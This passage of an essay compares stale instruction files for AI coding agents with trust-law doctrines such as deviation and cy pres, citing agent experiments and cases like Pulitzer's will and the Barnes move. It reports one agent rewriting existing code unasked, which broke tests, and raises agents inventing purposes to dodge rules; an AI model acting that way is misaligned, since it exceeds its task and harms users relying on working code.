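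Both studies count names and paths, which a program can look up. There seems to be no comparable figure for conventions, such as the unit used for money, where an out-of-date instruction contains no missing name for a program to detect.

### Following the file against the code

To see what agents do with outdated conventions, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with working code and passing tests. In each project, the instruction file required one set of conventions and all the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature that involved four or five choices between the two sets. There were 16 kinds of choice, including whether to use `print` or `logging` and how to store amounts of money. For each kind, the instructions required one option in some projects and the opposite option in others, so a model's general preference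 for an option such as `logging` couldn't explain the result.

Half of the 320 runs had an extra sentence, described below. In the 160 runs without it, 90.1% of choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. The rest matched neither.

Claude Code knowingly followed the file. It named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. One reply listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the file as the standard the code should meet.

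Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When the researchers restored the project's original tests, 17 of the 20 rewritten programs failed them. In one, the agent had replaced a type called `Column` with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import it. These failures don't prove that the new programs were broken, since tests for the old convention may fail even after a careful switch to a new one. But any other program that relied on `Column` would also have stopped working, and the user had asked only for a feature.

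Claude Code followed the file less than half the time on two kinds of choice, one of which was how to represent money. The reason is unclear because the results aren't broken down by which option the file called for. Claude Code may have refused to introduce decimals but accepted whole cents, which would bring its average near one half. Whatever the reason, the maintainer can't assume that every agent would follow her out-of-date line as readily as a line about `print`.

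*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger obedience. The researchers wrote ten rules in a file called STYLE.md and made the existing code contradict four or all ten of them. In 39 trials, agents followed the document on every contested point, even when it required the worse practice, such as dividing money into decimal amounts while the existing code used integer cents.

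This result complicates Xu and Wu's explanation that instruction files prevail because they rank higher. Each task in the STYLE.md trials told the agents to reread the file, so they apparently opened it themselves. If so, its text was tool output and ranked no higher than the code. Mohammadi and colleagues leave the cause open, but the order to reread the file may have given it authority, or models may favour written rules over examples.

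### A wrong rule compared with no rule

In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much harm a wrong rule does. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions and scored 3,385 decisions by whether the agent chose the better practice.

| What the agent had | Decisions for the better practice |
|---|---|
| A written standard that agreed with good code | 100% |
| Good code and no written standard | 33% |
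| Good code and a standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

A bad standard was therefore worse than none, because it stopped agents from learning the better practice from the code, as they otherwise did a third of the time. But just deleting a stale line may not be enough. In the middle row, all the code demonstrated the better practice, and agents still chose the worse one two thirds of the time.

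Agents can learn far more than that from code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which every existing file used the opposite of the convention agents would have chosen in an empty project. Agents followed the existing convention in 359 of 360 runs. The tasks included an instruction to follow existing conventions, which probably explains much of the difference. If the successor deletes the line about cents, an agent is more likely to use the new unit when its user also asks it to match the existing code.

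### A sentence that gives the code precedence

In the other 160 runs, Xu and Wu made that request a standing instruction by adding a sentence to the user's personal instruction file. They told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in their final reply.

| | Claude Code without | Claude Code with | Codex CLI without | Codex CLI with |
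|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The order to report conflicts can't have caused this rise by itself, since Claude Code already reported nearly all conflicts without the order and still followed the file.

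This result is discouraging for anyone trying to steer later agents. A user can cancel most of the maintainer's conventions with one sentence in a file the maintainer can't see, without having heard of her or knowing that her line exists.

### What the sentence costs when the file is right

Xu and Wu describe the file as outdated in every project, and they didn't test projects where the code was outdated instead. But the feature requests didn't mention conventions, so an agent could tell only that the file and the code disagreed. The agent would have seen the same project if someone had labelled the code as outdated.

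Their totals therefore set a limit on the cost. Suppose that one of the two conventions in every pair is better. Each kind of choice appeared about equally often in both directions, so in at least 336 of the 720 choices made with the sentence, the file required the better convention and the code used the worse one. Agents departed from the code in only 62 choices altogether. Even if all 62 were among those 336, agents copied the worse convention in most of them:

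(336 − 62) / 336 ≈ 0.82

By the same reasoning, agents followed the better file in at least 79% of such choices without the sentence, and in at most 18% with it. The sentence spreads bad code as effectively as it protects good code from a stale file.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used four real open-source projects where all the relevant code returned data in one format, and they wanted new code to use another. Agents never used the new format in 120 runs without a rule, but they used it and passed the tests in 117 of 120 runs with a rule in the instruction file. An instruction file can therefore start a change that has no example in the code. A user's sentence telling agents to favour existing code would probably block many such changes, though nobody seems to have tested the two together.

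When code conflicts with a rule about which parts of a program may use which others, the rule is nearly always newer than the code. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 such rules and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them when they were written, mostly through code older than the project's first instruction file. Their checker found only four rules that the code followed at first and broke later. In the project that was removing MUI, the number of MUI imports later fell from 132 to 74. An agent that gave existing code precedence over the rule might have added more.

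The sentence also gives poor guidance when the code mixes conventions, as it does halfway through a migration. In Zhu and colleagues' controlled project, agents received a similar instruction to follow existing conventions. When two of the three most closely related files had changed to a different convention, agents adopted it in only 49% of runs. Which files had changed also mattered. In one setting, moving two examples to different files raised adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. If the successor had converted only part of `billing` to hundredths of a cent, an agent's choice of unit could depend on which file it copied.

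The sentence makes sense for a user who often works in neglected repositories, but it would be a poor default for a harness. Xu and Wu make a better suggestion, which is for model makers to train models to check descriptions of the code against the code and to keep following rules such as "run the tests before you commit". Goals would still be a problem, because they fail the same check as stale descriptions. Ghimire and Damian advise teams to label goals as goals and list the current exceptions.

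The maintainer could have protected her line against change in the same way, by writing: "Amounts are integer cents. If the code in `billing` uses another unit, follow the code." This gives the code precedence only on the unit and leaves the rest of the file in force. No experiment has tested such a line, but agents responded reliably to explicit statements of priority in Xu and Wu's projects and in those of Zhu and colleagues.

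### Stale commands and paths

Code that follows a stale convention still runs, whereas a stale path leads to a missing folder, which gives an agent a chance to notice the error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three such lines from active projects. Each had been correct until the code moved, and had then survived between 2 and 13 later edits of its file. The researchers planted small bugs in the projects and had Claude Code fix them with the line left stale, corrected or deleted. They did 732 runs in total, using two models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

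| Project and outdated line | Used the old path: line left stale | Line corrected | Line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow: run the tests in `tests/ifds` | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub: put code for a new agent in `crates/core/src/agents/` | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog: `base_predictor.py` defines the predictor interface | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the file contained, so a benchmark that measured only whether they succeeded would not have detected the problem. The stale pyflow command ran no tests and ended with an error because the old folder no longer existed. But the agents had shortened its output with `tail`, which shows only the last lines of a text, so the system reported `tail`'s success instead of the command's failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the repair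 tested nothing.

Sonnet noticed the problem and tried again. It typically needed 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only clear difference in effort in any of the three projects, and it came from an exploratory analysis, so a stale path may usually add little work. But every agent that reaches the line may have to repeat that work. With the pyflow line deleted, Sonnet still needed 7.8 calls because it had to work out for itself how to run the tests.

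### Why obedience was nearly uniform in one study and not in the other

In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents obeyed the stale file in nine choices out of ten. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, they took the stale path almost always in one project and never in another. The main difference between the experiments is how often a task made the stale line relevant, not how sceptical the agents were.

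Xu and Wu designed every feature so that the agent had to choose between the file's conventions and the code's. For example, an agent that reports progress has to use `print`, `logging` or something similar. In the study of real stale lines, only the pyflow command was relevant to every task, because an agent that fixes a bug normally runs the tests afterwards. Agents followed that line in 78 of 80 runs, a result as uniform as any in the convention experiments. In cog, the stale line named a file that no task required, so the instruction never applied and the zero there doesn't measure compliance.

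The results from aghub support this explanation, because agents relied on the line most when they had no other place to start. They went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the problem, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function and its current location. Even with the more precise report, Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of its 20 runs.

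The consequences of obeying also differ. If an agent follows a stale line about `print`, the program works, nothing shows that the choice was wrong, and the result stays in the code. If it opens a folder that has moved, it finds nothing and looks elsewhere. Agents that took a stale path reached the current one in 130 of 133 runs. The first mistake therefore appears in the finished code, which Xu and Wu measured, while the second appears only in the record of the agent's steps.

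The maintainer's line about cents resembles the line about `print`. Almost every task in `billing` involves an amount, and code that uses the old unit runs without an error.

### Agents do not repair the file

None of the 732 runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues ended with a change to an instruction file, and no final reply suggested correcting the stale line. Agents used an old path in 133 runs, and the final reply mentioned the problem in only 21 of those. Sonnet usually mentioned the stale pyflow command if it came across it while checking its repair, but never if it came across it earlier, while reproducing the bug. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the task was to fix a bug, and agents might well have corrected the file if asked.

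Agents report more conflicts when asked to. With Xu and Wu's sentence, which required a list of inconsistencies, both agents named the conflicts in all 160 runs. The sentence also gives existing code precedence, but a user who doesn't want that could keep only the half that requires the list. However, the report would go to whoever assigned the task, who may not have permission to edit AGENTS.md or any interest in doing so.

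## What courts do when a trust no longer fits its circumstances

A trustee can end up in the same position as an agent with a stale instruction. Suppose the widow's terms forbid her brother to sell the house, and a few years after her death the nearby river begins to flood it every spring. Nobody will rent it, and the repairs use up the income from her shares, leaving less each year for school fees. The brother would ruin her plan by obeying her terms, but he would commit a breach of trust if he sold the house without permission. Unlike an agent, he can ask a court to change the terms.

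### Four ways to change a trust

The brother would ask for deviation. A court can change a term about how the trustee runs the trust if circumstances have changed and keeping the term would threaten the trust's purpose. The grandchildren would still get their schooling, paid for by the sale of the house instead of the rent.

Cy pres goes further, because it replaces the purpose itself, and it applies only to charitable trusts. If the widow had left her money to a hospital for polio patients, and the hospital no longer had patients because of vaccination, a court could redirect the money to children with another disease. The name comes from an Old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) traces the idea to Roman law. Someone had left a city money for yearly games in his memory, but such games were illegal. The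 jurist Modestinus thought it unjust to give the money back to the heirs, so he advised them and the city's leading men to look for a lawful way to commemorate the dead man.

England later had two versions of the doctrine. Judges used one to carry out the donor's charitable intention, while the other let the Crown redirect a gift regardless of what the donor wanted. According to Ryan, early American courts rejected the doctrine entirely, partly because they confused the two versions and distrusted English law. American courts came to accept it in the twentieth century.

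Traditionally, cy pres applies only if the specific purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable and the donor also had a broader charitable intention (Waldeck 2024, Jotwell). The Uniform Trust Code relaxes both conditions by presuming the broader intention and also allowing cy pres when the purpose has become wasteful. Under Utah's version (Utah Code § 75B-2-413), the property normally doesn't go back to the donor's heirs when the purpose fails.

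The Uniform Trust Code also broadens the doctrine of deviation. Under the Massachusetts version, *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, a court may change even the terms about who receives what, or end the trust, if the settlor didn't anticipate the circumstances and doing so would further the trust's purposes. The court must follow the settlor's probable intent as far as practicable. It may change terms about management without meeting that test if keeping them would be impracticable or wasteful, or would impair the trust's administration.

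The fourth method, decanting, may not involve a court. The trustee moves the property into a new trust with different terms. Many American states have recently passed laws that permit this within limits. Miller explains in *Delaware Court of Chancery Underscores Limits on Trust Decanting* that Delaware trustees can decant only if the original terms give them a present power to pay out the trust's capital. The beneficiaries' consent can't make up for a missing power, and a court can order the property traced and restored if the decanting was invalid.

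| Method | What it can change | Main condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | How the trustee runs the trust | Changed circumstances make a term threaten the trust's purpose | A court |
| Cy pres | The purpose of a charitable trust | The purpose is illegal, impossible, impracticable or, in many states, wasteful | A court |
| Modification under the Uniform Trust Code | Management, and in private trusts also who gets what | The settlor didn't anticipate the circumstances, and the change furthers the trust's purposes | A court |
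| Decanting | The terms, by moving the property to a new trust | The trustee has the necessary power to pay out capital | The trustee |

Judges sometimes confuse deviation with cy pres. *Confusing Cy Près* (Ryan 2023) examined published American decisions up to 2019. Waldeck reports in Jotwell that there were more than 1,300 of them, and that courts often used deviation to change a charity's purpose when they should have used cy pres. In states with the Uniform Trust Code, courts were more than twice as likely to make this mistake. It matters because a court that uses deviation never has to ask whether the donor had any broader intention, so it can replace the donor's purpose while describing the change as a matter of management.

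### Pulitzer's ban on selling the *World*

In 1909, Joseph Pulitzer, who owned the New York *World* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, added a section to his will that put his shares in both newspaper companies into a trust for his family, with his three sons as trustees. He died in 1911. The trustees could sell the St. Louis shares whenever they thought best, but he gave them no power to sell shares in the company that published the *World* "under any circumstances whatever". He also urged his sons and descendants to preserve the *World* as a public institution, run "from motives higher than mere gain".

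By 1931, that company's three New York papers had lost an average of about $812,000 a year for five years. They lost nearly $2 million in 1930, and the company had enough reserves to last about three more months. It agreed to sell the papers, and the sons asked New York's Surrogate's Court, which handles estates, for authority to take part in the sale. Fourteen of the fifteen people who stood to inherit the shares later were children, so special guardians represented them in court.

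The sons' lawyers argued that Pulitzer had forbidden only the sale of shares, and that this was a sale of newspapers by the company. In *In re the Estate of Pulitzer* (1931), the judge, Foley, found some support for this reading but preferred a broader ground. He held that when obeying a will would destroy the trust's property, the will carries an implied power of sale, even if it expressly forbids the sale. He reasoned that Pulitzer's main purpose must have been to give his children a fair income and leave the fund intact for his grandchildren. He thought a man with Pulitzer's business sense could not have wanted to keep the papers going out of vanity until nothing was left.

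Pulitzer's own words fit the opposite view at least as well. He wrote that he had sacrificed his health to the *World*, and his phrase "under any circumstances whatever" looks like an attempt to rule out this kind of exception. Foley answered that New York courts already recognised such emergency powers when Pulitzer made his will, so the law presumed he knew about them. His reply is legally sound, but it doesn't show what Pulitzer wanted.

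The judge refused to approve the contract itself, because the company had other shareholders and his court had no power over its internal business. The directors therefore had to choose between the buyer and a rival group of the papers' veteran employees. They sold to the Scripps-Howard chain, which merged the *World* into its own *Telegram*. The family kept the trust and the St. Louis paper. A New York court decision more than eighty years later cites the case for the rule that a trustee may sell assets the settlor wanted kept if economic circumstances have changed.

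### The Barnes Foundation's move

Albert Barnes collected paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others, and showed them in a gallery he ran as a school in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. In an agreement from the 1920s, he ordered that after his death the pictures stay exactly where he had hung them. He died in 1951.

Half a century later, the foundation that owned the collection was close to bankruptcy. GlobeSt's *Barnes Collection to Join Philly's Museum Mile* (2004) attributes this to both Barnes's restrictions and mismanagement. In 2002 the foundation's board asked for permission to move the gallery to central Philadelphia. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004), three local foundations promised to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved.

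In a preliminary ruling described in Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood*, Judge Stanley Ott said he would permit the move only if it was the least drastic deviation from Barnes's wishes. He told the board to find out how much it could raise by selling art it didn't display, and whether the move made economic sense. In December 2004 he allowed the move, having concluded that the foundation needed a more accessible site to survive. The plan for the new museum, five miles away, reproduced Barnes's arrangement of the pictures.

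Judge Ott's caution was useful because few people in the case had both the right and the wish to defend Barnes's terms. The attorney general's office normally enforces charitable trusts, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Ott rebuked one of its lawyers for "cheerleading" for the board. Students, a group of supporters and the county later tried to reopen the case. An opponent of the move, writing in Broad Street Review, complains that Ott turned them away for lack of standing. The Los Angeles Times article *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* reports that in 2011 he again declined to revisit his decision.

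### Girard's school, Buck's county and Franklin's loans

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant and banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to the city for a boarding school for poor white boys without fathers. The philosopher Barry Lam's *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019) repeats a description of Girard's will as the most litigated in history. The school could have kept following the will's terms, but the law on racial discrimination changed. Two Black boys applied with the support of the city and the state, and in 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that the school's public board could not turn them away because of their race.

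A Pennsylvania court responded by replacing the public board with private trustees so that the school could continue to exclude Black boys. New applicants then sued, again with the city and the state, and in 1968 a federal appeals court ended the exclusion. The court relied on the Constitution rather than on cy pres or deviation, so the result did not depend on Girard's broader intention. Girard College still educates children from poor families, now including girls.

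Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her estate to help the needy and support other charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. The estate was mostly shares in an oil company and seemed to be worth around $10 million, but its value rose to hundreds of millions after Shell bought the company. The trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. California's attorney general opposed the request.

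In 1986 the court refused and left Buck's plan intact, although she probably never imagined the circumstances. Other counties might have needed the money more, but Marin still had charitable uses for it, and cy pres doesn't allow a court to move a gift just because it would do more good elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new foundation in Marin took it over.

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. For 200 years, the cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to grow to about £131,000 in the first century, which is what compound interest would produce if every pound were always on loan and every borrower repaid:

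1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131,501

Most of that sum was to pay for public works after 100 years, and the rest was to grow for another century. But factories replaced workshops, apprenticeships declined, and few borrowers qualified, so the managers put much of the money into ordinary investments. Franklin's descendants sued for the Philadelphia fund in the early 1890s and lost. Both funds lasted the full 200 years, and his timetable and gifts to the two cities outlasted the loans that were supposed to produce the money. At the end, Philadelphia had about $2 million and Boston between $4 million and $5 million, less than he had forecast.

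### Whether specific terms last less well

In an *ACTEC Law Journal* article, Pennell and Weisbord write that the more specific a settlor's restrictions are, the less durable they tend to be. They call this the dead hand paradox. Horton (2023), who reviews the article in Jotwell, gives the example of a settlor who forbids the trustee to sell shares in a company that later collapses. A detailed term depends on more facts than a general one, and any of those facts can change.

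| Settlor | Narrower term | What happened to it | Broader aim that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer | Never sell the *World* | Ended 20 years after his death | Income for his family |
| Girard | Admit only white boys | Race restriction ended after 137 years | A school for poor children |
| Barnes | Keep the gallery in Merion | Court allowed the move after 53 years | Showing the pictures in his arrangement |
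| Buck | Spend the money in Marin County | Survived in court | Charity for local people |
| Franklin | Lend to young married tradesmen | Declined within the first century | A growing fund for two cities |

Four of the five cases fit the claim, but they don't support it as strongly as the table suggests. The cases are famous because people fought over them, so they tend to leave out specific terms that everyone followed without a lawsuit. It is also easy to decide afterwards which aim was the broad one. If the *World* had recovered and the St. Louis paper had failed, a judge might have called preserving a great newspaper Pulitzer's main purpose and the family's income a detail.

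Pulitzer's will offers a better comparison, because it treated his two papers differently. It barred his sons from selling the *World*, which they lost, but let them sell the *Post-Dispatch*, which the family's company kept until 2005. These outcomes don't show that the ban itself did any harm, because the *World* was losing money and the *Post-Dispatch* was worth keeping.

Buck's case suggests that the kind of detail matters more than the amount. "Marin County" is as specific as "Merion", but carrying out her term never threatened the fund, while keeping the gallery in Merion seemed likely to bankrupt the foundation. Franklin's 200-year limit was also precise, and it lasted because a date doesn't depend on how people earn a living, as his description of the borrowers did. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* draws a similar lesson from the Barnes case and advises donors to be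 specific but not to tie their wishes to a time or place unnecessarily. Buck's term is an exception, since it tied her gift to a place and still lasted.

According to Waldeck's summary in Jotwell, Ryan found that a gift over, a clause naming who gets the property if the original purpose fails, strongly predicts that a court will refuse to change a charitable trust. Courts were more willing to change trusts with educational, medical or broad public purposes. The gift for "benevolence and liberality" in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* failed from the start because its purpose was too general. The most durable terms seem to state a purpose clearly enough for someone to judge whether the trustee is pursuing it, while leaving the trustee free to choose the means.

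The maintainer's line has the weaker form, because it names only a means and leaves out the purpose.

### The words, the purpose or the living

Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, describe two extreme positions. One is that the living owe no deference to the wishes of the dead, because the dead no longer exist. The other is that the right to use up property during life includes a right to control it forever. They argue that what a settlor tries to control also matters. Pulitzer restricted how the trustees could invest, Barnes restricted how they could use the property, and the widow decided who would benefit. Each kind of restriction burdens the people who come later in a different way, so a single rule for all of them is too crude.

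Following the settlor's words makes a court's decisions predictable. A donor who expects a court to rewrite the terms may not give at all, and Simmons argues that a society that wants more charity should therefore enforce more restrictions on how charities use gifts. Waldeck doubts that donors consider this, because optimistic people may never imagine that their trusts will need changing. There is little direct evidence for either view. Strict reading also stops judges from presenting their own preferences as the settlor's purpose, and in the Buck case it protected Marin from a trustee that thought it had a better use for the money.

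The argument for following a settlor's purpose is that nobody can foresee everything. In his decision on Pulitzer, Foley quotes an Illinois court's rule that judges should do what the settlor "would have dictated had he anticipated the emergency". This works well when the settlor had one main aim, but less well when there were two that now conflict. The painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave part of Alfred Stieglitz's art collection to Fisk University, a small Black university in Nashville. According to Leslie (2013), in *Time to Sever the Dead Hand*, O'Keeffe chose Fisk despite its lack of museum experience because both Black and white visitors would be welcome there, and she restricted how it could show the art. When Fisk later ran short of money, it was no longer possible to both help the university and leave the collection alone. O'Keeffe had wanted both, so her purpose alone couldn't settle the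 question. After years in court, Fisk sold a half share of the collection to a museum in Arkansas for $30 million.

Lam would favour the living over the dead. He asks readers to imagine a law that let people vote in every election after their death. Almost everyone would object, since the dead can't learn anything new and don't suffer the consequences. He sees no reason to treat wealth differently. He points out that a company's founder already can't legally dictate business decisions after death, because markets change and such orders could destroy the business. Pulitzer used a trust to try something very similar, and by 1931 his order was destroying his business.

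The weakness of Lam's position is that "the living" rarely want the same thing. Marin's residents and their poorer neighbours wanted different things, as did the people for and against moving the Barnes. Someone still has to choose between them, and the settlor's purpose at least provides a standard that neither side invented for the dispute. Lam is more persuasive on cases like Girard's, where the purpose itself included an injustice. Following the will faithfully would have been wrong in that case, so the remedy had to come from outside it.

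### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists attribute these problems to the incompleteness of contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that explanation to AI systems. Nobody can write a contract that specifies what to do in every possible situation. People fail to think of some situations, and for others it costs too much to negotiate a term or to prove what happened. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect a court to fill it later with better information. Instructions to a machine are incomplete for mostly the same reasons, so a gap in them isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

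The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because the reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that courts and ordinary social expectations add implied terms to her contract, and that she may lose money or her reputation if she ignores them.

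Adding "never disturb anything" to the robot's instructions wouldn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, in which case nobody would care about the vase. They conclude that a machine needs to be able to predict what a community would consider wrong in each situation, and they compare this to how people learn from the norms around them.

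Today's agents are much closer to the human worker than to that robot, because they have learned from vast amounts of text about how people behave. An agent asked to bill $0.0004 per text message can probably work out that the maintainer didn't intend her rule to make the messages free. But it has her explicit instruction, and the general advice to use common sense doesn't cover when common sense may override a written rule.

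*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that methods of legal interpretation could help. Textualists keep close to the wording and to fixed rules for reading it. Purposivists look to the aims and principles behind the text. Other interpreters reason from earlier decisions in similar cases. A textualist agent would store the charge as zero cents, or perhaps refuse the task. A purposivist agent would choose a smaller unit. An agent that reasoned from precedent would check how the project had handled exchange rates or other small fractions.

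Kolt and colleagues doubt that AI systems can yet do purposivist reasoning well, though they expect improvement. The reasoning is easy for a charge that rounds to zero. The greater risk is that an agent, like a trustee, might find a convenient purpose for a rule in order to avoid following it. Kolt and colleagues also mention that the law of agency sometimes requires an agent to ask the person it works for to clarify an instruction. This duty could reduce the risk. The maintainer has left, but her successor or the user may be able to answer.

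### Noticing a conflict and having authority to resolve it

In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code nearly always detected that the file and the code disagreed, but it had no good rule of its own for choosing between them. The user's sentence favouring the code gave it only a crude rule.

A court has a test and the authority to apply it. The law gave Foley the power to release the sons from the ban but barred him from choosing their buyer. He had to hear from guardians for the children, who might not have wanted what the sons wanted. He also had to publish his reasons, so that a higher court could review them and later judges could use them. An agent hears from the user who assigned the task. If it explains its choice in a final reply, the next agent normally doesn't see the explanation.

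A court's decision also settles the question for every later trustee. Once a judge has allowed the sale of the flooded house, the brother's successor doesn't have to ask again. But if an agent departs from the maintainer's line in AGENTS.md to bill the text messages correctly, the line stays there, and the next agent has to decide the same question again. One agent may store the charges in hundredths of a cent while another, working on the same program, rounds them to zero.

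Revising an instruction file is closest to decanting. Someone writes a new version, copies over the lines worth keeping and drops the rest, without asking a judge. Unlike a trustee in Delaware, who needs a power that the settlor granted, an editor of AGENTS.md needs only permission to commit.

The maintainer could borrow the test for deviation and write it into her file:

> Store amounts as integer cents, so that rounding errors can't unbalance the books. If a price is smaller than a cent, this rule defeats its purpose, so switch every amount to the smallest unit that works and update this line in the same commit.

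This version states her purpose, limits how far an agent may depart from her words, and makes the decision available to later agents. Her successor would also have learned from it what to preserve. No published experiment has tested whether agents apply such a clause only when its condition is met. Some agents might treat it as permission to change the unit whenever that makes a task easier, so a cautious maintainer would also require a person to approve the change.

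## Which instructions survive later editing

The maintainer's line can steer agents only while it remains in the file. The first factor in the chain is the probability that it remains, which depends on what later editors do. Most editors add new lines and leave existing ones alone. The greater danger to her line is an editor who replaces most of the file in one commit.

### Files that nobody edits and files that keep growing

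Studies differ widely on how often people edit the files that configure AI tools. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies, about half of which had such files, and found that 73.8% of the files had never changed after their first commit. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at rule files for code editors with built-in AI, such as Cursor. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 6,145 configuration files for agents. The table compares these three papers with three studies from earlier sections.

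| Study | What it counted | Only one recorded change, usually the file's creation |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of many kinds in companies | 73.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Rule files for AI code editors | 64.0% |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | Agent configuration files | 58.5% |
| Shanto and colleagues | Instruction files changed in pull requests | 40.4% |
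| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Instruction files for Claude Code | 33.0% |
| Zarzycki | All of a project's top-level instructions together | 18.2% |

Much of the spread probably comes from what each study counted. The company figure includes settings, saved commands and definitions of specialised agents, which people may have less reason to revise than a list of rules. Zarzycki treated a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one unit, so an edit to either counted, and included only popular, recently active projects. Age also matters, because a file that is a few weeks old has had little chance to change. Two thirds of the files in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* were less than six months old.

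The best evidence on growth comes from Chakrabarti's *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (August 2026), which tracks 247,694 instruction lifetimes in 1,867 public repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file rose 226% from its first version, more than tripling. This doesn't conflict with the company figure, because Chakrabarti could measure growth only in the 1,801 files with at least two versions, which excludes files that were never edited.

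The average also overstates typical growth. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files that grew far more must account for most of the 226%. Among repositories with such files, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost some.

When people edit these files, they mostly add to them. Shanto and colleagues sorted the headings that people added and deleted into sixteen topics, and additions outnumbered deletions in every one. For example, people added 959 headings about building and running the program and deleted 239. Of the 1,540 rule changes that Cai and colleagues analysed, 296 were deletions. The developers they surveyed mostly changed rules after the AI had made a mistake, typically by adding a prohibition instead of editing an existing rule.

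The maintainer's line is fairly likely to survive in both kinds of file. In the first kind nobody edits it, and in the second more and more lines are added alongside it.

### The chance that someone deletes a line

Chakrabarti measured how long individual instructions last by splitting each version of a file into separate commands and matching them with those in the next version. Two commands counted as the same if their wording was similar enough. This usually works well, but if an editor changed "integer cents" to "decimal cents", the line would probably count as having survived even though the rule now required the opposite. The figures therefore measure how long text lasts, which is only a rough guide to how long rules last.

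The deletion hazard is the chance that an instruction still present is individually deleted at the next commit. Only commits that change the file count, so a line doesn't age while nobody edits its file. Chakrabarti found that the hazard falls with age, although one might expect it to rise because old lines are more likely to be out of date.

His explanation is that people forget why a line is there. Suppose the maintainer's successor finds "store all amounts as integer cents" and wonders whether the program still needs it. If she knows about the books that didn't balance, she can check whether that could happen again. If she doesn't, she would have to remove the line and see what goes wrong. Even that test can mislead her, because two lines may prevent the same mistake, so removing only one would do no visible harm. To be certain, she would have to try every combination of lines. The median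 file in the study ended with 39 instructions, which gives 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations, so it is much easier to leave the line alone.

The model turns this into a formula. An editor deletes a line only if she can still recover its reason and, knowing it, finds that the line is surplus. For a line of age *a*, counted in commits, the hazard is therefore approximately the product of two chances:

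h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that the reason is still recoverable and s(a) is the chance that the line is surplus. To survive, a line has to escape deletion at every commit, so its chance of lasting until age *a* is:

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

Chakrabarti assumed that ρ, the chance of recovering a reason, shrinks by a constant proportion with each commit, as e^(−ba), and estimated the forgetting rate *b* at 0.222. At that rate, ρ halves about every 3.1 commits. Chakrabarti estimated *s* at 0.072, so the hazard at the first later commit is 0.072 × e^(−0.222), or about 5.8%.

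If the hazard stayed at 5.8%, the chance of surviving 20 commits would be 0.942²⁰, or about 30%. But under the fitted model, each commit's hazard is about 80% of the previous one's, because e^(−0.222) ≈ 0.801. The table shows how quickly the two cases diverge.

| Later commits to the file | Lines left if the hazard stays at 5.8% | Lines left if it falls at the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
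| 5 | 74% | 82% |
| 10 | 55% | 77% |
| 20 | 30% | 75% |
| 50 | 5% | 74% |

The right-hand column levels off because the hazards form a shrinking series with a finite sum:

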